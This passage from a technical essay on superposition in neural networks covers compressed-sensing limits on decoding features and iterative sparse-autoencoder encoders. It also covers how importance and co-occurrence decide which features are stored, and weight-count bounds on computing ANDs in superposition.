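The same counting of sets gave a width of order k² for one-step readout because the interference from k features had to stay below a fixed error ε, and the probability of failure was exp(−dε²/2k). Restricted isometry only limits the error relative to the length of the whole list, which grows as √k, so k disappears from the exponent. Basis pursuit works under this looser condition because its answer must reproduce h exactly, and the true list is the only sparse list that does.

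### Subtracting one feature at a time

Matching pursuit shows more directly how interference can be removed. Take four features in three dimensions with these directions:

- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0)
- C = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- D = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose C is active with value 1 and D with value 0.5, so h = (0.6, 1.1, 0.4).

| Feature | True value | Inner product with h | After subtracting C |
|---|---|---|---|
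| A | 0 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| B | 0 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| C | 1 | 1.24 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

With these directions as probes, no single threshold can separate active from inactive features in one step, because the inactive feature B has a higher readout than the active feature D. Matching pursuit starts with C, which has the largest inner product with h, and subtracts 1.24 times C from h. Most of B's readout was interference from C, so it falls to 0.11, leaving D with the largest readout. Orthogonal matching pursuit then fits C and D together, which recovers their exact values, 1 and 0.5, and leaves no residual. Plain matching pursuit instead subtracts 0.38 times D without refitting, then returns to C and lowers its value from 1.24 to 1.06. Each further round brings the estimates closer to the true values.

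At each step, only the largest readout has to belong to an active feature. In the running example with 4,096 dimensions, the largest readout is about 1.4 among active features and about 0.76 among inactive ones, so the first choice is almost always right. If later choices are also right, the standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.156 with 100 features left to about 0.11 with 50 and 0.05 with 10.

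### The boundary between success and failure

For the running example, k ln(m/k) is about 920. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same m and k and compares 920 dimensions for a nonlinear decoder with 20,000 for a linear one. Both figures leave out constants, which can be large. With standard bounds for random matrices, the restricted isometry argument requires about 160,000 dimensions, more than the 65,536 with which Kerdock directions already guarantee one-step readout.

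The actual limit is far lower and can be found geometrically. All lists of m numbers whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a polytope, the m-dimensional counterpart of an octahedron. Each combination of active features and signs corresponds to one of its faces. The matrix A projects the polytope into d dimensions, where some faces end up inside the projected shape instead of on its surface. *Living on the edge* (2013) explains that basis pursuit succeeds exactly when the face for the active features is still a face after the projection.

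By counting the surviving faces, Donoho and Tanner, in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, found where recovery breaks down for random directions. When m is much larger than d, nearly all active sets are recoverable if d exceeds about

2k ln(m/d),

and all of them are if d exceeds about

2ek ln(m/d),

where e is 2.718. Just below the first boundary, basis pursuit fails on nearly all inputs, and just above it, it succeeds on nearly all. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, report from experiments that many other kinds of random matrices have the same boundary. The second formula is less certain as a boundary. It gives a width that is enough, but *Living on the edge* lists the existence and exact location of a sharp transition for all active sets as an open question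 when k is proportional to m.

For the running example, the formulas give about 1,300 and 3,100 dimensions.

| Active sets that must work | One-step readout | Basis pursuit, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| A typical set of 100 | 15,300 | 1,300 |
| Every set of 100, values from −1 to 1 | At least 38,000 | 3,100 |

A layer with 4,096 dimensions is therefore wide enough for basis pursuit in both cases, but too narrow for error-free one-step readout in either. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a transition at about 2k ln(m/k), which would be 1,840 dimensions here. Donoho and Tanner's formula has d instead of k inside the logarithm, which accounts for most of the difference between the two results.

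### Bits and noise

The number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how many features can be stored, because a single real number of unlimited precision could encode any amount of information. Naming one of the 10⁴⁴² possible sets of active features takes about 1,470 bits (log₂ 10⁴⁴²). Recording each active feature's strength on a scale of 16 levels would add 400 bits.

Shi and colleagues give the corresponding limit for finite precision. If each activation lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least r to be distinguishable, then d activations can carry at most d log₂(1 + 2R/r) bits. Specifying which features are active requires only 0.36 bits per dimension in 4,096 dimensions, but 7.3 bits per dimension in the 200 dimensions that are enough with exact arithmetic.

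Noise has a similar effect. Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise allows at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per dimension, where S is the signal's energy divided by the noise's. In 200 dimensions, a decoder can reliably identify the active set only if the noise has less than 1/26,000 of the signal's energy. The noise limit rises to about a quarter of the signal's energy at 1,300 dimensions and one and a half times at 4,096. These limits apply to the best possible code and decoder, so basis pursuit needs cleaner activations. In a real layer, anything in the activation vector that isn't a weighted sum of the listed features also counts as noise.

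A network could use fewer dimensions than compressed sensing requires if it did not represent features linearly. Vompa gives the example of a code that lists the indices and values of the k active features, which takes only order k numbers. But a small error in an index would replace one feature with an unrelated one, whereas a small error in a weighted sum of directions changes the recovered values only slightly. He also argues that the index code would be very hard to learn by gradient descent.

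### What an outside analyst can decode

A researcher who has recorded a layer's activations can run as many decoding steps as needed, but standard sparse autoencoders use only one. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that no encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinear function can match the best sparse decoder on every k-sparse list, even when A has the restricted isometry property. The m inner products that the encoder computes all depend on the same d activations, so they can vary in at most d independent ways. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, and the earlier calculations for one-step readout suggest that it can be small when features are sparse enough.

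Several researchers have therefore built iteration into the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, introduced MP-SAE, whose encoder runs matching pursuit with learned directions. On four vision models, it explained more of the variance in activations than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the ones it selected together for a given input overlapped less. We would expect this from an iterative decoder, since only active features interfere. Costa and colleagues don't claim that MP-SAE is better in general, and they note that a greedy method can make early choices that aren't the best overall.

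Vompa proposed a second design, IHT-SAE, based on iterative hard thresholding. It starts from the output of a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest readouts. In each step it rebuilds the activation vector from the current estimate, uses the remaining error to correct all the values together, and again keeps only the k largest. The number of steps therefore doesn't depend on k, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one step per active feature.

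He compared the designs on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents. "Added loss" is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
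| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Matching pursuit and IHT both helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, while 16 iterations of IHT gave a higher loss than a single step. Vompa attributes this to the steep fall in activation strengths in language models, which suits a method that removes the strongest features first. Variance explained was about 0.999 for every design on Qwen3-4B, so it couldn't be used to compare them.

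Better reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. The guarantees of compressed sensing assume that the decoder knows A, but a researcher has to learn the directions from data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much this matters on activations generated from known features. They decoded with FISTA, which repeatedly corrects all the feature values together and shrinks them towards zero, and tested it on combinations of features missing from the training data. When FISTA was given the true directions, a classifier using its output had about 97 percent accuracy in detecting whether one chosen feature exceeded 0.5, even with 10,000 features.

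With learned directions, the results depended on the number of features. For 100 features in 47 dimensions, about a thousand training samples were enough for the recovered values to match the true ones almost perfectly. With 10,000 features, the average correlation fell to about 0.3. Keeping the directions learned by an SAE and replacing only its encoder with FISTA hardly improved recovery, because many of the directions were wrong.

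This is consistent with the gains from MP-SAE and IHT-SAE, which learn their directions together with the iterative encoder. On real activations, however, iterative encoding has so far helped only a little in detecting known properties. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, classifiers that used FISTA with learned directions averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for a linear probe on the raw activations.

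### What the network itself can use

The neurons in the network's next layer read features in one step instead of running basis pursuit, so none of them can reliably read a feature that only an iterative decoder can recover.

A transformer, however, could spread the steps of a decoder across its many layers. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) constructs weights that do this. The prompt contains measurements of an unknown sparse list and the vectors used to take them. In each layer, the attention step corrects the current estimate, and the neurons after it shrink every value towards zero and set the small ones to zero. With enough measurements, the error falls exponentially with the number of layers. In tests with 20 unknowns, 3 of them nonzero, and 10 measurements, trained transformers predicted a new measurement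 more accurately than ISTA and FISTA did in 12 iterations.

This result only weakly supports the claim Vompa cites it for, that language models could store features more densely than a standard SAE can read. The construction solves a different problem. It gives every unknown value its own coordinate in the network's activations, so a list of m values takes a width of 2m + 2. A million features would need about two million dimensions, and at that width superposition would be unnecessary. The theorem also requires the number of measurements to grow as the square of the number of nonzero values. It proves that transformers can decode quickly, but not that they can achieve the k log(m/k) width of basis pursuit.

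Matching pursuit would fit the residual stream more naturally, since it only needs to keep the d-dimensional remainder. A neuron could detect a feature and write the negative of the feature's representation vector back to the stream, so that the feature no longer interferes with others in later layers. But to handle a million possible features, the model would need neurons that can detect each of them. Removing a feature would also hide it from later layers unless the model stored its value somewhere else. Decoding 100 active features would take 100 layers if each layer removed one, although a layer could remove several strong features at once.

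Vompa suggests that successive layers might refine their estimates in a similar way, but he says the link to how language models work is speculative. MP-SAE's lower added loss on Qwen3-4B shows that its reconstructions preserve more of what later layers depend on. It doesn't show that those layers recover the same features, or that they do so in several steps. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. A network might therefore benefit from features it can't read individually, if their combined effect on the next layer is useful.

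## How do importance and co-occurrence decide which features are stored?

At least 200 million directions fit in 4,096 dimensions if overlaps of up to 0.1 are acceptable, so a layer that stores a million features has room for many more. Whether training adds another feature depends on the loss. A network that leaves a feature out makes an error every time the feature is active. Storing the feature removes most of that error, but the feature then interferes with every other feature whose direction overlaps its own. Elhage and colleagues call these two effects feature benefit and interference.

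We can estimate both for the running example, with random directions and the best ReLU readout. Suppose the network adds one more feature, as common as the others. Each time this feature is active, storing it reduces the squared error on it by about 0.87, from 1 to 0.13. It also adds 1/d to the variance of the interference on every other readout, which raises their combined squared error by about 0.26. Storing the feature at full length therefore reduces the total weighted error only if errors on it are weighted at least 30 percent as heavily as errors on one of the others. A shorter vector would interfere less, but the network would also read the feature less reliably. The network leaves out features of much lower importance, even if many nearly orthogonal directions remain unused.

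### Ignoring a feature, sharing a dimension or giving it one

To find where one outcome replaces another, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with two features and one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1. They varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared the results with the exact losses for storing only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

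The boundaries follow from a short calculation. Let the second feature have importance I, no greater than 1. If the model drops it and always returns its average value, the loss is I times the feature's variance, or

I(p/3 − p²/4).

If the model stores the features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active. Each readout is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is

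p²(1 + I)/6.

Sharing the dimension is better when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

For equally important features, this means an activation probability below 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the probability must be below 0.16. The same limit applies if the second feature is ten times as important, but the model then drops the first feature when the probability is above the limit.

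At the boundary, the loss curves of two solutions cross, so the best vector for the second feature jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change in physics and call their plots of the outcomes phase diagrams. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, who calculated the exact loss for a version of the model without biases. He found a further regime in which two important, frequently active features lie along the same direction, even though they are independent. When both are always active and equally important, this solution has a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.33 for each of the other three solutions. If the model has biases, dropping one feature gives an equally low loss.

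With three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues considered four solutions. The model can drop the third feature, drop one of the first two, store the third and one of the first two in opposite directions along one dimension, or store the first two that way and give the third its own dimension. They left out solutions in which all three features overlap. If the first two are equally important and all three are rare, the formulas above show that, as the third becomes more important, the best solution is first to drop it, then to have it share a dimension with one of the others, and then to give it its own dimension once it is more important than the other two.

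How often a feature occurs also affects whether it is stored. In another experiment, five equally important features in two dimensions were each active on 5 percent of inputs, and the model arranged them in a pentagon. Making one feature rarer moved its neighbours closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the lowest-loss solution dropped it and put the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Gradient descent often got stuck in the higher-loss arrangement, so a trained model may not store the set of features that minimises its loss.

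Elhage and colleagues also trained models on 400 features of equal importance and frequency. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, as the earlier calculation for fixed p predicts. If the number of features had grown exponentially, as in the packing count, the increase would have been far larger.

### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice of features as the division of a fixed budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

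Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and falls as overlaps grow. A feature with no vector has capacity 0. Each member of an opposite pair has capacity 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the "dimensionality" that Elhage and colleagues measured in their toy models, where many features clustered at such fractions.

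The capacities of all the features add up to at most d. To see why, let G be the matrix of inner products ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, and let P be the projection matrix onto the space that the columns of G span. Since PG = G, the diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the inner product of column i of P with column i of G. Column i of P has squared length Pᵢᵢ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Gᵢᵢ² ≤ Pᵢᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ².

So Cᵢ is at most Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to its rank, which here is at most d.

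This limit doesn't cap the number of features, because a feature's capacity can be very small. In the running example, a million features share 4,096 dimensions, so the average capacity is at most about 0.004. A threshold readout still detects nearly all the active features. As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity describes how the directions are arranged and doesn't measure how accurately a decoder can recover a feature.

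Scherlis and colleagues use capacity to derive a rule for which features a network stores. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that any division of the total capacity among features can be achieved with some set of vectors. The marginal benefit of a feature's capacity is how much a small increase in it would reduce the loss. At the lowest loss, this benefit must be equal for all features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit at a capacity of 1 is at or above this common level. It gets no capacity if its marginal benefit at zero capacity is at or below that level.

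Sharing dimensions also requires diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity is worth more than the last, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension each and the others none.

### A worked allocation

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model with a different task from the 2022 toy model. It has to output a single number,

y = v₁z₁² + v₂z₂² + … + vₘzₘ²,

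where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The model squares each of its d activations, adds them up and adds a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ(‖aᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of zᵢ⁴, which is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. The first term is the error in each feature's own contribution, and the second is interference. Raising κ increases the weight of the first term only, so interference carries relatively less weight.

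Minimising the loss gives

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3),

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The number λ is chosen to make the capacities add up to d. A feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ is at least λ, and nothing if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(κ − 1). The importances of features that share dimensions can therefore differ by a factor of at most (κ − 1)/2. At κ = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, this factor is 1 and sharing stops. At or below that value, the d most important features get a dimension each and the model ignores the rest.

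Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis κ is 1.8/p, so sharing requires p below 0.6. As an example, the table gives the capacity of each of four features in two dimensions, with importances of 8, 3, 2 and 0.5.

| Importance | p = 0.6 or more | p = 0.2 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
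| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

At p = 0.2, κ is 9 and λ is 4. The first feature's importance exceeds λ, so it gets a full dimension. The second gets (8 × 3/4 − 2)/6 = 0.67 of a dimension, and the third gets 0.33. The fourth gets nothing because its importance is not above 1. It gets some capacity only when p falls below about 0.095. At p = 1/10,000, as in the running example, features can share dimensions even if one is almost 9,000 times as important as another.

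The rule of equal marginal benefit doesn't depend on the details of this model, but the formula for Cᵢ and the threshold of 3 require quadratic activations, squared error on the single output, and independent features with mean zero. A feature could share a dimension without being sparse. For example, a feature that follows a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero, but its kurtosis is 6, which is above the threshold.

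Scherlis and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends by training their own model and that of Elhage and colleagues with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU functions (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). In their own model, all three functions produced an abrupt switch in capacity between 0 and 1 when features were common and gradual sharing when they were rare. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, capacity stayed near 1/2 over a large region, which suggests that features were stored in opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in that model shared capacity even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, whereas in the quadratic model such a feature always gets its own dimension.

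### Features that exclude or accompany each other

These calculations treat features as independent, but the loss from an overlap depends on how often the two features are active together. The table gives the loss for the earlier example of two equally important features in one dimension, with only their co-occurrence changed. Each feature is active on 10 percent of inputs, and their values vary independently between 0 and 1. In the last column, both features have the same vector and each readout is the average of the two values.

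| How the features occur | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without any error. When two features always occur together, storing them in opposite directions is worse than dropping one, and the best solution is to store their average.

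The trained models of Elhage and colleagues behaved in much the same way. In two dimensions, they put features that never co-occurred in opposite directions. With two pairs of features that always co-occurred, they placed the members of each pair at right angles. With three such pairs, which don't fit in a plane that way, they placed the members of each pair side by side. In a larger model with two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between the sets. If real networks do the same, features that are active together may interfere much less than random directions would.

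When features are common as well as correlated, the model merges them. Elhage and colleagues trained models on three co-occurring pairs of features in which the two values varied independently. When the features were active on less than about 5 percent of inputs, the model stored all six. As they became more common, it merged one pair, then two, then all three, using a single direction for each merged pair. Each direction represented the sum of the pair's two values, and the model discarded the difference. Principal component analysis (PCA) likewise keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

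### When interference helps

Merging two features loses the difference between them, but the loss is small if they rarely differ. Suppose three features always have the same value z, and a layer stores them in one dimension with vectors of 1/√3 each. The activation is √3·z, and each readout is exactly z. Only a third of each readout comes from the feature itself, and the rest is interference from the other two.

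Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and looked for it in data with realistic correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared. They then trained the 2022 toy model at different widths on the resulting 1.6 million lists of ones and zeros. The features and their directions are known in this toy model, unlike in a language model.

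With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, brought them back. Prieto and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways to store m features. If the model relies on a ReLU to remove interference, each feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about m. If it relies on correlations, the squared lengths only have to add up to d, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the first total is 50 times the second.

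The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. A linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance in the month words, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", so the readout for "Christmas" rose when "December" was present. When all twelve months appeared, their contributions to the "Christmas" readout almost cancelled.

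Context mattered even more for "Beatles". When it was the only active word, the model barely reconstructed it. In ordinary text, the model explained more than half of its variance. The other words improved its readout on 81 percent of the validation samples that contained it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept its readout low. The feature thus benefited from both correlations and nonlinear filtering.

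How a word was stored also depended on its frequency. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably did not reach it with either decoder. As the layer got wider, the months became orthogonal to one another before the rarer Roman numerals did.

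These results differ from those of Elhage and colleagues, whose models placed correlated features at right angles when they could, largely because the number of available dimensions differed. In both studies, correlated features had similar directions when dimensions were scarce and separate ones when there was more room. The data also differed. In the 2022 experiments, the strengths of co-occurring features varied independently, so merging their directions always lost information. Word counts from real text vary mostly along a few directions, which makes shared directions more useful.

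Clusters and circles do not prove that a layer stores the features in them. Words for which the model explained less than 30 percent of the variance still appeared in the right clusters, because the model placed them according to the words they occur with. Circles can also form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers modulo 113, with every pair of numbers appearing only once, and its representations of the numbers also formed circles because the calculation required their sines and cosines.

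### Why low coherence is the wrong test for correlated features

In the example with three identical features, all the directions coincide, so coherence is at its maximum of 1 and the condition kμ < ε rules out even one active feature. The packing count would allow only one direction in this one-dimensional layer. But all three readouts are exact on every input that occurs.

Coherence counts every overlap in full, whether or not the combinations it would distort ever occur. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the expected squared error of a linear readout that takes this into account. For features with mean zero, it is

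tr[(C − I)Σ(C − I)ᵀ],

where C = BᵀA again contains the overlaps between probes and representation vectors, Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature values, and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. For uncorrelated features with equal variances, this reduces to the earlier formula, in which every overlap between features adds error. If the features are correlated, the overlaps can cancel one another. For the three identical features, every entry of C is 1/3 and the error is zero.

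To judge a trained layer's code, we therefore need to know which features occur together, and we can't learn this from coherence or the number of directions.

### Unusual combinations

A code that relies on which features usually occur together can fail on unusual combinations. If only one of the three features above is active, with value 1, all three readouts are 1/3. The activation is the same as if all three were active with value 1/3, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

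Prieto and colleagues' word models show a milder version of this problem. "Christmas" is common enough to have a fairly long vector, but when it appeared alone, its readout was 0.2 instead of 1. The negative bias that prevents false detections in December also lowers the readout when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a network might need to understand without the usual context.

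A layer may also store an unusual combination correctly while the method used to read it fails. The artificial activations that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used to compare decoders include this case, because certain features never appeared together in the training data. For example, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 together only in the test. A classifier trained to detect feature 1 can do well in training by also relying on feature 2, which is always present when feature 1 is. It can then miss feature 1 in the test, where feature 2 is absent.

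With up to 500 features, a linear probe was about 83 percent accurate on the new combinations. An iterative decoder reached 92 percent with directions it had learned from the data and about 97 percent with the true directions, so the activations contained nearly all the information needed. SAEs had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations. With 10,000 features, many of the iterative decoder's learned directions were wrong, but it still did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones.

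In these tests, the activations were fixed mixtures of the features, and the layer had not been trained to exploit co-occurrence. The tests show that a readout can fail on new combinations even when the layer has kept the information, but they don't measure how much information a trained layer loses by merging correlated features. The tests on real language models didn't include new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

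Some inputs are designed to contain unusual combinations of features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) find in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that interference between features is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs, though it is not the only possible cause.

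## Does computing with features run out before storing them?

A layer that stores features only needs enough dimensions to represent which ones are active on the current input. In the running example, specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits. But suppose a later layer has to compute a million new features, each the AND of two stored ones (active exactly when both are). The same weights serve every input, so they have to encode all million rules, which takes millions of bits. A network can therefore reach the limit of what it can compute long before it runs out of room to store features.

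### Counting the weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound based on this difference. Their network receives m features that are each 0 or 1, with at most two active, and has to return an ordered list of m′ ANDs. A single architecture must be able to compute any such list, with only its parameters changing from one list to another. The proof counts the lists:

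1. Choose m′ pairs of input features. There are m′! orders in which to list their ANDs, and each order is a separate task.
2. Two tasks can't share the same parameter values, because the network would then give the same outputs for both, and would get at least one of them wrong.
3. Distinguishing m′! tasks takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′.

For a million outputs, this comes to 18.5 million bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least order m′ log m′ parameters. A network with d neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has order d² parameters, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, d neurons per layer can compute at most order d²/log d features. The bit count doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the network uses its parameters.

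The bound still holds if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which activates one of the chosen pairs. They keep only tasks that differ from one another on more than twice the permitted fraction of inputs, so no parameter setting can stay within the permitted error on two of them. If the network may fail on 10 percent of inputs, computing a million outputs still requires 14.5 million bits.

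A trained network can represent its outputs along any directions, so requiring them in a particular order may seem artificial. Even without that requirement, choosing which million ANDs to compute out of 500 billion possible pairs takes at least 19 million bits. If the network has to compute the AND of every pair, there is only one possible set of outputs, so the bound disappears unless a particular order is required. The bound therefore depends on how arbitrary the set of outputs is. Shi and colleagues point out that it limits an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, and that a network for one particular task may need far fewer parameters.

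A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. With one usable bit per parameter, it could specify about 910,000 ANDs in an arbitrary order. With 16 bits per parameter, it could specify about 12 million. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters could specify about 4 billion ANDs. The limit depends on the total number of weights, so width determines it only when the number of layers is fixed.

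Adler and Shavit suggest extending the argument to language models by imagining one architecture trained on many different shuffles of the same text. If sufficiently different shuffles always produced different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words. They don't prove this assumption, and it can't hold for every model. A trillion words would require about 2.4 trillion 16-bit parameters, so in any smaller model some very different shuffles must produce the same function.

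### Building a network near the limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their bound, with order √m′ log m′ neurons. For each output, they choose a small random set of neurons and send both of its input features there. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond only if both inputs are active. The sets overlap, so neurons also respond weakly to other features, but averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes this noise. The outputs are exact, so errors don't build up when several such networks are chained. Features that appear in many of the ANDs need separate treatment, because their sets would cover too many neurons.

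Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found the same routing in small networks trained on logical formulas.

This construction is efficient only when very few features are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons needed by order k2ᵏ log m. For k = 100, k2ᵏ alone is more than 10³². The lower bound still applies, because inputs with up to 100 active features include those with two. Capacity therefore can't grow faster than order d²/log d for these tasks, but a layer with 100 active features may fall far short of that.

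### Computing every pair at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study how to compute the ANDs of all pairs of features, the task to which the counting argument doesn't apply. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of them are active. A later layer reads the AND of features i and j by averaging the outputs of the neurons that connect to both. If the number of active features stays fixed as the total number of features m grows, the required width grows only as a power of log m.

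That power can matter a great deal. The proof uses (log m)⁸, which Shi and colleagues calculate as about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, with base-2 logarithms. A direct calculation for the running example gives a smaller but still very large width. Suppose each neuron connects to each input with probability q. If i is active and j is not, the neurons connected to both will respond to the other 99 active features, with an average error of 99q. Keeping this below 0.5 requires q to be about 0.005, so only one neuron in 39,000 connects to both inputs in any given pair. To have at least one neuron for each of the 500 billion pairs, the layer needs about 1.1 million neurons. This is very few for so many outputs, but more than one per input feature. A more elaborate readout might need fewer.

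These figures assume that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, each neuron also picks up interference from all the features it connects to. With the random connections above, a neuron connects to roughly m/√d features, and each adds noise of about 1/√d. If the signs are mixed, the total noise is about √(m/d^1.5), which is small only if m is below d^1.5. The width d must therefore be above m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give this figure in their abstract, although one of their theorems gives √m.

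The next layer can't use all these outputs at once, since it has only one probe per neuron. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. To read a particular pair, the probe adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the others. Random weights don't depend on which ANDs are useful, so the useful ones have to be selected by later weights. Finding an AND with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

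### Several layers of computation

If a network feeds these approximate ANDs into another layer of ANDs, their errors can grow at every step. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with layers that correct errors by pushing each feature's value back towards 0 or 1. They give a proof sketch that a network of width

d ≈ m^(2/3)k²

can carry out a logical circuit with m features at each step, apart from logarithmic factors. The circuit may have many steps, but no more than k features can be active at any of them. The network may also fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

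For the running example, m^(2/3) and k² are both 10,000, so the formula gives 100 million dimensions. Even without the logarithmic factors, it gives fewer dimensions than features only if fewer than ten of the million features are active. There is weak evidence that real models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite a study that found regions around GPT-2's activation vectors where small changes hardly affected the output.

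For a fixed number of active features, the formula allows about d^1.5 features. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can probably store and compute with about d² features, and suggest that sparse autoencoder dictionaries should grow at that rate. They give the d² estimate informally in an appendix and don't prove it.

| What a 4,096-dimensional layer can do | Growth | Number of features |
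|---|---|---|
| Store features, with any two active | exponential in d | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Store and compute with features, estimate of Hänni and colleagues | d² | 17 million |
| Compute arbitrary lists of ANDs, upper limit of Adler and Shavit | d²/log d | 1.4 million |
| Carry out a deep circuit, theorem of Hänni and colleagues | d^1.5 | 260,000 |

The last three figures leave out constant factors, and the second and fourth also leave out logarithmic ones, so they show only rough scale.

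These limits are compatible with exponential storage at fixed k, because a layer can store a feature without any later layer using it. But if an earlier layer computes the feature, the weights that compute it also count towards the limit. A network could fill an exponentially large set of directions only if simple rules produced most of the features, as when a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable.

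The results support the claim that the packing count is a loose upper limit, but they add a constraint to the ones the claim lists, which are sparsity, readout, importance and co-occurrence. Adler and Shavit's limit depends on the number of weights and on how arbitrary the required functions are, and it applies even with two active features and any readout. How strongly it constrains a language model is uncertain, because nobody knows how regular the functions such a model has to compute are.

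### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

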